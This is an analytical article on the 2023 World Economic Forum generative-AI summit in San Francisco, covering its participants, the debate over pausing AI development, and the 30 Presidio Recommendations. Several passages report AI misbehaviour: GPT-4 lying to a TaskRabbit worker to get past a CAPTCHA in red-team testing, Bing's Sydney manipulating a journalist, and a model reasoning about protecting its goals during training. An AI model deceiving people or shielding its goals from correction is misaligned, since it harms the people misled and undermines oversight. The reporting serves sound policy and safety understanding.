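# The World Economic Forum's Responsible AI Leadership summit at the Presidio, San Francisco, April 2023

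## The meeting and the people who took part

"Responsible AI Leadership: A Global Summit on Generative AI" was a meeting in San Francisco from 26 to 28 April 2023 about AI systems that produce text, images, code and other content. The World Economic Forum (the Forum), the Geneva-based organisation behind the annual Davos meetings, hosted it in partnership with AI Commons, a non-profit. The Forum counted more than 100 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society, who spoke off the record. In June 2023 the Forum published the Presidio Recommendations, 30 recommendations from the discussions, and launched a membership initiative, the AI Governance Alliance.

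The participants met at the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, its technology-policy office in the Presidio, a former army post near the Golden Gate Bridge. The Forum describes its work as public-private cooperation, and member companies supply most of its money. Amir Banifatemi, one of the summit's four co-chairs, was a co-founder and director of AI Commons, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI* (2023). In contrast to the Forum's corporate members, the supporters of AI Commons are AI practitioners, academics and non-governmental organisations with an interest in the common good, according to the World Economic Forum's *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023), the press release that followed the summit.

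### The months before

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025).

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which developers train on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word from the words before it. Given a question, the trained model predicts a likely first word of an answer, then the next, and so on. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics and was another of the co-chairs, stressed on the World Economic Forum's podcast *Radio Davos* that this is all the model was built to do. People who hear fluent sentences assume that the speaker can also tell true from false, but that assumption fails for ChatGPT. Cathy Li, the Forum's head of AI, added in the same episode that nobody fully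 understands how size affects these models, and that scientists have seen unpredictable new abilities appear in models past certain sizes.

A model of this kind is also a foundation model, a general model on which developers build many applications. For example, a company's internal help desk and a tool for summarising doctors' notes can run on the same model. This makes it harder to write rules, because they could apply to the general model, to each application, or to both.

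On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported that it still invented facts and presented them as true, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "still flawed, still limited". Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and if the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories did not want to stop AI development in general. They also asked governments for new regulators,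 tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic content from real, auditing and certification, and liability for harm. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

Legislators in Brussels, meanwhile, were rewriting the draft EU AI Act, which sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. Software for deciding whom to hire, for example, counted as high-risk. General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme because people can put them to any use. On 27 April, the second day of the summit, the European Parliament's political groups agreed that systems such as ChatGPT should have to meet additional requirements before going on the market, as Mangin reported in *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*. Two parliamentary committees adopted the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press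 release. The text was a negotiating position and not yet law, but it concerned binding duties, which the people at the summit had no power to create.

### Why the Forum called the meeting

Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder and executive chairman, set out the case with Li in *The key to responsible AI development* (2023), an article published in the Oman Observer on the summit's first day. They wrote that generative AI was changing professional and creative work quickly, and that the chance to guide it was "closing fast". The dangers they listed were disinformation, upheaval in the labour market, concentration of control over data and computing power, and possibly "existential risks to humankind". This list overlaps heavily with the pause letter's.

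Schwab and Li took the letter, and the row over it, as evidence that "stakeholders" urgently needed a good-faith process to agree on shared guidelines. They neither backed the pause nor argued against it. A pause would have applied to the handful of labs able to train something beyond GPT-4, with governments stepping in if the labs didn't stop. Shared guidelines apply to everybody but are voluntary until a government adopts them.

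Li gave the same reason on the podcast a couple of weeks after the event, as did Schwab in the press release. Both said that the window was closing, so the time to act was now. They cited the speed of development, but neither explained what else would close the window or how anyone would know it had closed.

The third co-chair was Pascale Fung, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. She told World Economic Forum interviewer Robin Pomeroy that governments and organisations had already agreed on many ethical principles for AI, but nobody had a settled way of making models follow them. She said discussions of the subject also tended to leave out the people who build the systems, and she wanted chief scientists and engineers at the meeting.

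### Three days off the record

The participants met in panel discussions and working sessions. The World Economic Forum's *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023) says that the recommendations emerged "through a bottom-up process" and that participants reached consensus on "critical areas" of governance.

A rule against quoting anyone encourages people to say more when employees of competing companies meet with officials and critics, but it also prevents anyone who was absent from checking what happened. The report contains no vote tally or dissents and attributes no recommendation to any participant. Li, Benjamin Larsen, Hubert Halopé and Lucia Velasco, who wrote it, all worked for the Forum. "Consensus" could mean that everyone in the room agreed with a sentence, or that nobody objected strongly enough to have it removed.

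### Who is on the lists

The Forum names 109 people at the back of the report: 4 co-chairs, 8 steering committee members, the 4 authors and 93 "contributors".

The fourth co-chair, alongside Banifatemi, Fung and Rossi, was Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela, a technical fellow for AI at LinkedIn. Six of the steering committee's eight members worked for companies, three of them for Meta. The committee included some of the best-known names in the field: Yoshua Bengio, head of the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms; Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta; and Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google. The other members were Esteban Arcaute and Mona Diab of Meta, Pilar Manchón of Google, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania.

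The 93 contributors divide as follows. The Forum lists their job titles and employers but not their nationalities, so the countries are those of the employer or its parent company. The company row is approximate because some firms could plausibly be assigned to more than one country.

| Sector | Contributors | Share | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 52 | 56% | About 40 US; UK 4, China 3, Japan 3, Canada 2 |
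| Universities and research institutes | 15 | 16% | US 6, Hong Kong 3, UK 2; Canada, Chile, Germany and Uruguay 1 each |
| Non-profits and professional bodies | 12 | 13% | Nearly all US |
| Governments | 8 | 9% | Singapore 3, US 2; Brazil, Denmark and Rwanda 1 each |
| OECD | 1 | 1% | International |
| Forum staff | 5 | 5% | International |

More than half of the participants came from business. Of the 87 who worked for neither the Forum nor the OECD (the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries), roughly 60 had American employers. Including the co-chairs, the steering committee and the authors barely changes the business share, which is then 60 of 109, or 55%.

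Some of these people would fit in more than one row. The company row includes Joshua Cohen, a political philosopher at Apple's in-house university; Sara Hooker, who ran Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company that builds language models; and Cyrus Hodes, who gave both the image-generation company Stability AI and the Harvard Kennedy School as affiliations. Without these three, the row would still have 49 of the 93. Banifatemi, counted here as a non-profit director, could arguably move into the company row, because he introduced himself on the World Economic Forum's podcast as an investor and said he was putting his own money into several generative AI companies.

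The companies on the list include Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Apple and IBM, as well as younger firms that built or distributed models, such as Adept and Hugging Face. Many others used AI more than they made it. Duolingo, the language-learning company, has three people on the list, the same number as the government of Singapore.

Singapore sent the most senior official, Josephine Teo, its minister of communications and information. She was listed with her deputy secretary, Gwenda Fong, and her ministry's chief technology adviser, Ruimin He. The American officials were Anil Dewan, a senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, and Matthew Graviss, chief data officer at the State Department. Denmark sent its tech ambassador, Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen, and Brazil sent its deputy consul-general in San Francisco, Eugenio Garcia. Joris Cyizere was acting head of Rwanda's Centre for the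 Fourth Industrial Revolution. Counting Cyizere as a government participant is a judgement call, since the centre also belongs to the Forum's network. The list includes nobody from the EU's institutions, which were closer than anyone else to passing a law on AI.

Civil society had 12 places, two of them for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association. None went to a trade union or consumer organisation, which is awkward for a report that recommends the "active participation of workers" in the shift to AI.

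A few people on the lists had a public record of concern about the most serious risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had written a book on keeping control of machines more capable than humans. Jeffrey Ladish was head of AI insights at the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, and Yolanda Lannquist directed AI governance at The Future Society, a policy non-profit. The prominent signatories whom the Future of Life Institute listed beneath the pause letter include Bengio, Russell and Tom Gruber, a co-founder of the voice assistant Siri and a contributor at the summit. They also include the founder of The Future Society and the executive director of the Center for Humane Technology, although this is not evidence of what Lannquist or Ladish thought of a pause. Other participants may have signed, since the institute printed only a sample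 of the signatures. On this evidence, supporters of the pause took part in the summit, including one on the steering committee, but they were a small minority of those named.

### Who is missing, and how much that proves

None of the 109 people lists OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an employer. Google's four representatives appear under Google or Google Research. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, has two contributors: chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and chief responsible AI officer Natasha Crampton.

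The absence of these three companies matters more than that of any other three would. OpenAI had made ChatGPT, which prompted the meeting, and GPT-4, the benchmark in the pause letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had offices in San Francisco. Fung wanted the chief scientists and engineers of these systems to attend. The lists include such people for Meta's models and some of Google's, but not for ChatGPT or GPT-4.

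The Forum calls the 93 people "contributors" and nowhere states that each of them attended or that each endorses all 30 recommendations. A steering committee member may have only given advice, or lent a name, without attending. Because the meeting was off the record, some participants may also have asked not to be listed, so an OpenAI employee could have attended all three days without being named. It is safe to conclude only that none of these three labs put its name to the recommendations.

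### What participants have said about the three days

The organizations involved have said very little publicly about the meeting. *Responsible Generative AI Leadership Summit*, by the co-host AI Commons, is two short paragraphs that mostly repeat the Forum's description, though it calls the 2023 meeting a "first edition". *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI*, a web page by the company Beamery, notes in one line that its co-founder Sultan Saidov contributed.

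Pomeroy's interviews are the fullest record of the meeting. He spoke to "a dozen or so" of the participants, and his introductions place Fung, Rossi, Banifatemi and Hodes at the event, which is firmer evidence of attendance than the lists. But he asked them about AI and hardly at all about the meeting. Fung spoke before the discussions were under way, since she referred to what the group would take up "in the next three days".

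On 7 June, in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence* conference (2023), Teo recalled a visit to San Francisco at which "thoughtful leaders" had warned her about AI's dangers. She may have been describing a different trip from the one for the April summit, because she described a house full of start-up founders, did not mention the Forum, and dated the visit to "last month", which would be May.

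## What participants said on the record

Radio Davos, the Forum's weekly podcast, broadcast nine of the interviews that Pomeroy recorded in San Francisco. He spoke to "a dozen or so" people, so a few recordings seem never to have been broadcast. Rossi and Fung opened the series on 24 May 2023, according to the World Economic Forum's listing. Crampton of Microsoft and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, followed on 1 June in *AI as a common good?* (2023). Cansu Canca, a philosopher at Northeastern University, and Hooker of Cohere for AI appeared in *Responsible AI* (2023) on 8 June, and Banifatemi and Hodes appeared in *'AI will either compete with us or augment us'* (2023) on 15 June.

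At the end of the first episode, Pomeroy promised an interview with Russell for the following week, but the next episode featured Crampton and Wolf instead. Russell's interview didn't come out until August, when he had an episode to himself. The Forum had published part of it much earlier, in a video in which Russell defends the pause letter. That video is now dated 2 January 2025, but a blog post, *What the letter demanding to pause AI experiments is really about* (2023), had recommended it by 30 May 2023. A second World Economic Forum video, *Understanding AI Development*, has much the same content. In a third, *3 Leading Thinkers on How to Make AI Work for Humanity*, Hodes, Canca and Fung repeat points from their interviews.

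No video of a panel from the three days appears to be public. AI Commons lists no recordings on its page about the event, and the filmed Forum session *State of Gen AI* comes from a different summit, in November 2023. The interviews include a little of what was said on the panels, because Pomeroy sat in on some and asked his guests about remarks made there.

### For and against a pause

Of the nine, only Russell argued for a pause. He told the World Economic Forum that critics had misread the letter as a ban on AI research. Companies had built a powerful technology faster than governments could write rules for it, so he wanted them to stop developing and releasing stronger models until the rules caught up. He worried more about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at every kind of intellectual work, which several companies were openly trying to build.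 People would then have to keep control of something more powerful than themselves forever, and nobody had worked out how. Russell compared going ahead anyway to a nuclear industry that can't get containment to work and decides to generate electricity from open explosions.

He did not think GPT-4 was such a system, and he expected trouble from its users sooner than from the model. For example, a propagandist could have it read the social media pages of a million people and write each one an article designed to weaken their support for Ukraine. If that worked on one reader in ten, the propagandist could target 50 million people the same way that afternoon.

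Russell also suggested what would close the window for action, which Li and Schwab had not specified. He cited Paul Berg, an organiser of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed limits on their own genetic experiments. Looking back in 2008, Berg concluded (in Russell's paraphrase) that it is too late to regulate a new technology once commercial interests dominate the conversation. More than half of the summit's named participants came from business, so by Berg's test the summit may already have come too late.

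Crampton wanted "a plan of action" instead of a pause. She told the World Economic Forum that companies and policymakers should agree on how the technology works, share the methods that already reduce its risks and work out what new laws it needs. A pause, she said, would interrupt important research, including research on making the models safe. This only partly answers the letter, because its signatories wanted the six months for safety work. There is a serious argument that safety researchers need more powerful models to study, which would strengthen her objection, but she didn't make it. Microsoft also had an obvious interest in the question. Although the letter would have left its existing products alone, Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and stood to gain from GPT-4's successors.

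Three others separated research from release. In the World Economic Forum's *We need to talk about AI* (2023), an edited version of the first episode, Rossi said she wanted to speed up research but take care over deployment. Researchers need to understand the models to fix them, she said. Fung agreed that research was going well but thought deployment was too fast. She was thinking of the thousands of start-ups building on ChatGPT, some with the best intentions. A small company might launch a medical advice service without knowing that some of the answers were wrong, and without doctors on staff who could tell. Banifatemi told the World Economic Forum that if anything had to slow down, it should be release, since the public should not be exposed to models "in the works".

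Fung said that developers should be confident they can mitigate a system's harms before they release it. Applied strictly, that condition might have kept ChatGPT off the market, but it would not have stopped anyone from training a larger model, as the letter sought to do. The difference matters if a model can be dangerous before its release, or if a company that has paid for a stronger model won't hold it back once a competitor releases one. Rossi, Fung and Banifatemi did not address either point. Russell thought that a sufficiently capable system could escape control, partly because of what happens to a model during training.

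### Goals in a machine that predicts words

Pomeroy asked Russell to repeat an argument he had made on a panel the day before. Developers adjust perhaps a trillion numbers inside a language model until it predicts human writing well. People usually write for a purpose. A politician writes a speech to win office, an academic writes an article to convince colleagues, and somebody in a chat room may be trying to get a date. A model with the same purposes would be good at producing the same words, so Russell thought it reasonable to assume that models acquire goals of their own in training. When something in a conversation activates one of these goals, the model would start choosing words that advance the goal as well as fit the conversation.

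Russell's main example was Sydney, the alter ego of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. When Roose tried to change the subject by asking for advice on buying a rake, the chatbot answered and then went back to declaring its love. Russell said the natural explanation was that the chatbot had a goal, but granted that there could be other explanations.

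Rossi reminded the World Economic Forum that developers built the machine only to predict the next word. This does not refute Russell's guess about such goals, because a simple task can require complicated machinery. Rossi described the task that developers set the model, whereas Russell was guessing at the machinery that a model develops to do the task well. The weak step in his argument is the inference from the chatbot's words to a lasting goal. A model might produce the words of a lovesick chatbot without such a goal, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. By Russell's own account, Roose had invited the chatbot to give free rein to its dark side, which makes a melodramatic reply rather plausible as text. This may be little comfort to the person who receives it, since a model that plays a manipulative character consistently enough can do much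 of the harm that a manipulative character would.

Russell's other example was a lie told by GPT-4, and he got parts of the story wrong. In his account, GPT-4 worked out that it could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, by paying someone on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve it. He said it told the worker that it had a visual impairment, used the answer to log in, and admitted the lie when someone later asked about it.

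OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's account of the model's risks, confirms that the model lied to the worker but not that it confessed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested early versions of the model as part of OpenAI's red teaming, in which testers deliberately probe a system for weaknesses. The testers had the model write out its reasoning as it worked. When the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was dealing with a robot, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse, which it then sent to him. Russell called that reasoning a confession, but the model wrote it before it lied.

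A fuller log, the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, shows how much of the plan came from people. The testers instructed the model to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a fake name and a debit card with $250 on it, and a researcher operated the web browser for it. The worker opened the account, but the login page had a CAPTCHA too. The model proposed passing this one to another copy of itself, so the researcher deleted the idea and wrote in a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker asked his question after solving one of them. The model never logged in, because the last CAPTCHA timed out before it could submit his answer.

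Nobody told GPT-4 to lie, although giving it a fake name somewhat encouraged it to. The episode is good evidence that the model could deceive a person to finish a task. It provides little evidence about goals acquired in training, because this goal came from the testers' prompt. ARC also found the versions it tested ineffective at copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, which supports Russell's view that GPT-4 was not about to go rogue.

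Later evidence bears more directly on Russell's proposal that language models acquire goals by imitating people. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape future models, apparently to protect goals it believes its developers wanted. This makes it harder to dismiss talk of goals in language models, but it doesn't show that the goals come from imitation.

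Some participants thought such worries distracted from harms already under way. Without mentioning Russell or the pause letter, Canca told the World Economic Forum that the risks of AI were huge but had little to do with the Terminator. A faulty risk score can wrongly deny a patient treatment or keep a defendant in jail, and in her words "the fairness question kills people". Yann LeCun of Meta, who sat on the summit's steering committee, was apparently blunter. Russell complained that LeCun had accused him and others of being prophets of doom "just yesterday", but he did not say where, so LeCun may or may not have said it at the summit. Russell replied that they were asking the industry to work on containment, as nuclear engineers do, not predicting doom. He thought most AI developers did not consider safety at all.

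### Rules for models or for their uses

One panellist had asked whether the law should regulate the models or the people who use them, and Pomeroy put the question to several of his guests. Rossi wanted rules for applications and liked the draft EU AI Act's focus on uses. She thought that declaring the models themselves risky would be "a big mistake" that held back innovation in Europe. She also argued that testers cannot know which kind of bias to look for until they know what a system is for, since a hiring tool and a medical tool can be unfair in different ways. In her scheme, the companies that build general models would mostly have to give their customers information, and whoever put the models to use would have heavier duties.

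Wolf took the same view and compared regulating models to regulating computers. He said a model that invents news stories is fine for a novelist but unacceptable for a newspaper. A chatbot that gives health advice needs strict rules, he said, while one that helps writers get started needs hardly any. He doubted that developers could build all the necessary guardrails into the model itself.

These views suited both employers. IBM was aiming at narrow business uses, where the model's purpose is fairly clear. Hugging Face hosted some 200,000 models, datasets and demonstrations that other people could download, and Wolf acknowledged that a company giving things away does not really monitor what people do with them. That is a problem for his proposal, because regulators who police uses need some way to find out about those uses.

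Hooker expected the first rules to focus on the point of use, because it is easier to spot misinformation on Twitter than to trace it back through everyone who helped produce it. But once a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) are on the internet, nobody can reliably tell who is running it or what it has written. Editing generated text makes its watermarks harder to detect. Research-only licences don't help much either, since people had recently ignored them and shared the files. She wanted some checks at each stage, from the model to the final product.

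Russell had "some sympathy" for regulating how AI is used. Nobody, he said, would blame a calculator's manufacturer if a murderer used it to work out a lethal dose. But a calculator only outputs numbers, and ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment case against a real academic and cited newspaper articles that did not exist. He said developers design these systems to produce plausible text, and an invented reference is perfectly plausible. The usual remedy is to have thousands of people rate the model's answers and train it on their ratings, which Russell likened to saying "bad dog" and hoping for the best. He said companies that told users to learn which prompts to avoid were blaming the victim. He wanted rules that a system must satisfy before release, with no exception for companies that could not make their systems comply.

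Russell mainly wanted rules about conduct. A machine must not pass itself off as human or give the public medical, legal or investment advice that a person would need a licence to give. Rossi and Wolf would presumably regulate medical advice too. Their approaches differ on general chatbots, which have no single application. ChatGPT will answer a medical question whether or not anyone sells it as a medical product, so a regulator who waits for a defined use before acting may leave it unregulated for a long time. Russell's approach deals with this case better. For a model that a company has built into a hiring tool, Rossi's point about testing seems right.

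Neither approach tells engineers how to make an AI system act in accordance with human values or intentions, a problem they call alignment. Fung said that the models "will not sign anything", so a code of conduct can bind engineers but not the software. Pomeroy asked Canca where in the system the ethics could go. Canca had no answer, and did not think any of the breakout sessions she attended had found "a great solution". The Forum reported consensus on critical areas of governance, but people can agree on what a model should do without knowing how to make it do that.

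### Codes of conduct, national law or a world body

None of the nine argued that voluntary codes would be enough. Crampton, who oversaw Microsoft's own voluntary code, said that it would be unrealistic to expect every company to adopt the most responsible practices, and that the law should give everyone a baseline of protection. In the summer of 2022, when she had early access to GPT-4, she asked it to write a bill regulating AI. She considered the result a decent first draft with some legal errors.

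Russell criticized codes more bluntly. He argued that companies can make money by giving the public medical advice without a licence, so some will do it unless the law punishes them. He wanted "regulation with teeth", meaning penalties that apply even if no victim sues, just as police fine drivers for speeding before they kill anyone. When companies complained about the cost of human supervision, he replied that a business with revenue from hundreds of millions of users could afford to supervise what it told them. He also thought safety served the industry's own interests, and pointed to nuclear power, where the number of new plants each year fell by a factor of about ten after the Chernobyl disaster.

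Canca wanted companies to use both law and ethics, and drew on her years in medicine. Medical law sets boundaries, but it can't settle every decision on a ward, so doctors rely on medical ethics for the rest.

Hodes wanted to regulate AI "at a world level" and pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency and Cold War arms control agreements, but admitted that he did not yet know what the equivalent for AI would look like. There was a precedent for broad agreement, since the G20, which includes China and Russia, had adopted AI principles from the OECD. But those principles are general commitments to things like fairness and transparency, which governments accept much more readily than inspections of their laboratories.

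Wolf doubted that a general body for AI would achieve anything concrete. He said international aviation rules work because they cover something specific, commercial airlines, and he would welcome similar coordination on particular dangers of AI. Russell suggested a similarly specific first global rule, that everyone should have the right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. He said he had yet to meet anyone who really objected. The rule would work better worldwide, because otherwise people who wanted to deceive others could operate from countries without it. He answered the common objection that China would race ahead of any country that regulated AI by saying that China had already proposed stricter rules than the United States was likely to adopt.

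### The pause question in late 2026

The labs did not hold the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter, but three years later the idea of slowing down has far more support inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Musk had signed the 2023 letter. The other three lead or represent labs that were missing from the summit's lists.

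Amodei (November 2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined what a law might contain. Labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and allow evaluators on site, and the government could block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, as Crampton and Banifatemi did. But a power to block training would let the government restrict the research that Banifatemi wanted to leave alone and Rossi wanted to accelerate, and in that respect the plan is closer to Russell's position than to theirs. It remains a proposal, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has dismissed it as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit.

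## The 30 Presidio Recommendations

The World Economic Forum published the Presidio Recommendations on 14 June 2023, almost seven weeks after the summit. The document has a one-page introduction, five pages of recommendations, and four pages naming the authors, organisers and contributors. Each recommendation is one to five sentences long. Li, Larsen, Halopé and Velasco, who wrote the document, divided the recommendations into three parts: 1 to 16 are about developing and releasing generative AI, 17 to 21 about open innovation and international collaboration, and 22 to 30 about social progress.

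| Numbers | What the authors want | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 12 | Precise shared terms; a public that understands the models' limits; openness about how developers work | Everyone, with experts defining the terms; developers and companies for 12 |
| 3, 4, 8 | Discussion of human values during design; feedback from a representative range of people | Developers and policymakers; nobody named for 8 |
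| 5, 6, 14 | Benchmarks, tests for particular uses, diverse red teams, measures of social effects | Developers and policymakers |
| 7, 13, 15 | Responsible release; step-by-step review; "sandboxes" for testing systems under supervision | Developers, businesses, regulators and policymakers |
| 9, 10, 11 | Traceable data and models; provenance records for content; disclosure of machines | Developers and AI companies, with policymakers for 9 |
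| 16 | Updated copyright law | Policymakers and legislators |
| 17, 18, 19 | Joint research; an open registry; shared data, code, models and computing power | Companies, researchers and policymakers |
| 20, 21 | International standards; a global governance initiative | Standards bodies; policymakers |
| 22, 23, 24, 25 | Support for affected workers and communities; AI literacy; critical thinking; adaptation to social change | Everyone for 22; schools and community institutions for 23; nobody named for 24 and 25 |
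| 26, 28 | AI for health care and climate; AI expertise inside government | Governments |
| 27, 29, 30 | Computing for researchers; access in developing countries; models for neglected languages | Governments and companies |

Several recommendations are addressed to "all stakeholders" or "public and private stakeholders", terms that cover nearly every organisation. The recommendations for companies that build AI use "should". Only three of the 30 recommendations use "must": standards bodies must work across borders, schools and community institutions must teach people about AI, and everyone must keep its effects on society in mind.

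Only recommendation 16, on copyright, is an explicit request to change existing law. That is surprising, because none of the nine people Pomeroy interviewed had argued that voluntary codes would be enough. Wolf, who was an intellectual property lawyer before he co-founded Hugging Face, told the World Economic Forum that there was far too little discussion of what rights people have over training data and who owns what a model produces. The Presidio Recommendations touch on training data rights in calling for attribution and legal reuse of existing content, but they don't address who owns a model's output.

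### From four themes to 30 recommendations

On 1 May, three days after the summit, the World Economic Forum announced four themes: transparency, accountability, global access, and collaboration with open innovation. Most of the detail under these themes is also in the June list. Provenance labels became recommendations 10 and 11, and auditing, data tracing and red teaming went into recommendations 5, 6, 9 and 13. The "resource centres" for sharing data and computing power resemble the public platforms in recommendation 19. Shared terminology, the last item in May, became recommendation 1.

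One item became narrower between May and June. In May the Forum asked for clear communication about how models use data. The Presidio Recommendations, published in June, ask developers and policymakers to agree on ways of tracing data for audits, but don't explicitly ask anyone to tell the public what data a model was trained on.

The June list also includes licensing, an international agency, a global governance initiative, copyright and support for workers, none of which appear among the May themes. The text may have become tougher in the weeks between. But the Forum presented the themes as examples of what participants had discussed, so it may have left these topics out in May.

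### Review and release

Recommendation 13, the most demanding of the 30, calls for policymakers and businesses to create a review process for models and products, "similar to the detailed checks used in clinical trials or car manufacturing", and to continue it after launch. It also calls for an independent auditor or international agency to oversee the process, with certification or licensing as an option.

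In a clinical trial, a company tests a new drug on a few volunteers and then on larger groups of patients, and a regulator can refuse to let it on the market. Trials have force because of this power, which the Presidio Recommendations don't mention. They also don't specify what a developer has to show about a model or who pays the auditor. They treat an auditor hired by the developer as interchangeable with an international agency that has its own inspectors, though the two would be very different. The comparison with medicine is also imperfect because a trial tests a drug against a particular disease, whereas a foundation model has no particular use. Rossi preferred to regulate applications for this reason.

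The Presidio Recommendations include models as well as products, which matches Russell's position rather than Rossi and Wolf's. Recommendation 5, which adds tests for specific uses to general benchmarks, is closer to Rossi and Wolf's. As an example of a strict review, Russell told the World Economic Forum about the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements for AI that helps doctors make diagnoses. By his account, the vast majority of systems fail to meet them.

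Joanna Bryson, a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin and one of the contributors, defended audits later that June at a Forum meeting in China, in remarks that the Forum broadcast. She said that auditors check banks without finding out how the synapses in the employees' heads work, and could likewise check whether an AI company had followed good practice without examining every number in its model. This is a good answer to companies worried about trade secrets, but it is less reassuring about safety, since a company can follow good practice and still train a model that nobody understands.

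The Presidio Recommendations are vaguer about release. Under recommendation 7, producers should be "held accountable" for releasing models responsibly, "without compromising safety", but there is no detail on who would hold them accountable or how safe a model must be. The heading is "Adopt transparent release strategies", but nothing under it is about transparency. Hooker had told the World Economic Forum that there was no common standard for responsible release, and the recommendations don't include one.

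In his interview with the World Economic Forum, Banifatemi said he wanted "controlled release", which is almost the same wording as recommendation 7. Fung and Russell set stricter conditions. Fung wanted developers to be confident before release that they could mitigate the harms, and Russell wanted systems that couldn't follow the rules to stay off the market. Either condition could stop a release, but recommendation 7 probably couldn't, because it leaves the decision to each producer.

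As of December 2026, EU law provides part of what recommendation 13 called for. The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order a company to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

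A company doesn't need the AI Office's permission to release a model, so these powers are not a licensing system. The part of the Act most like a clinical trial is the assessment that high-risk systems, such as hiring software, must pass before they go on the market, although in many cases the provider does the assessing. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules, including this assessment, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the rules start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

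The AI Office may also be too small for its job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Companies can sign a code of practice for these models, which includes evaluations before deployment. But in July 2026 the signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Under these clauses, a company could consider deploying an unsafe model if its competitors were already doing so. The AI Office replied that companies could invoke them only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and safeguards. A licensing authority could refuse the first unsafe model, so a second company could not use it to justify deploying its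 own.

### Open models against safe release

Recommendations 18 and 19 are in tension with recommendation 7. Recommendation 18 is for producers and researchers to contribute source code, models, datasets and benchmarks to an open registry for the research community. Recommendation 19 is for policymakers and AI providers to share such resources more widely. Governments and companies could build public platforms with open access to computing power, data and pre-trained models, and treat them as a "digital public good" across borders.

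A developer who discovers a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can fix the model or switch it off, but can't do either to copies that others have downloaded. Once the weights are public, anyone can train away the model's safeguards and run it without oversight. Larsen, one of the four authors, mentioned misuse by bad actors as a risk of open models when he introduced Wolf's interview, two weeks before the recommendations came out. The recommendations contain no such warning. Recommendations 18 and 19 use the word "responsible" and mention certification in passing, but include no other safeguards.

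There is also a good case for openness. Wolf compared an open model to a car whose bonnet the owner can lift. Outsiders can inspect the model and its training data instead of trusting the company that made it. He also worried that a few companies would end up controlling the field. Hooker was concerned that many researchers can't afford the computing power to audit large models. Her laboratory lent them some, which she called "a Band-Aid", and she wanted national plans covering five to ten years. Recommendation 27, on public investment in computing for researchers, is close to what she asked for.

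Both ideas had precedents. Larsen described BLOOM, a large language model that thousands of researchers from many countries had built with the help of public resources. Hugging Face, Wolf's company, already ran something much like the registry in recommendation 18, so it had an obvious interest in the idea. Crampton was more guarded. She did not think that revealing the inner workings of AI systems to everyone was the right response to worries about "black box" AI, since the public and specialists need different kinds of information.

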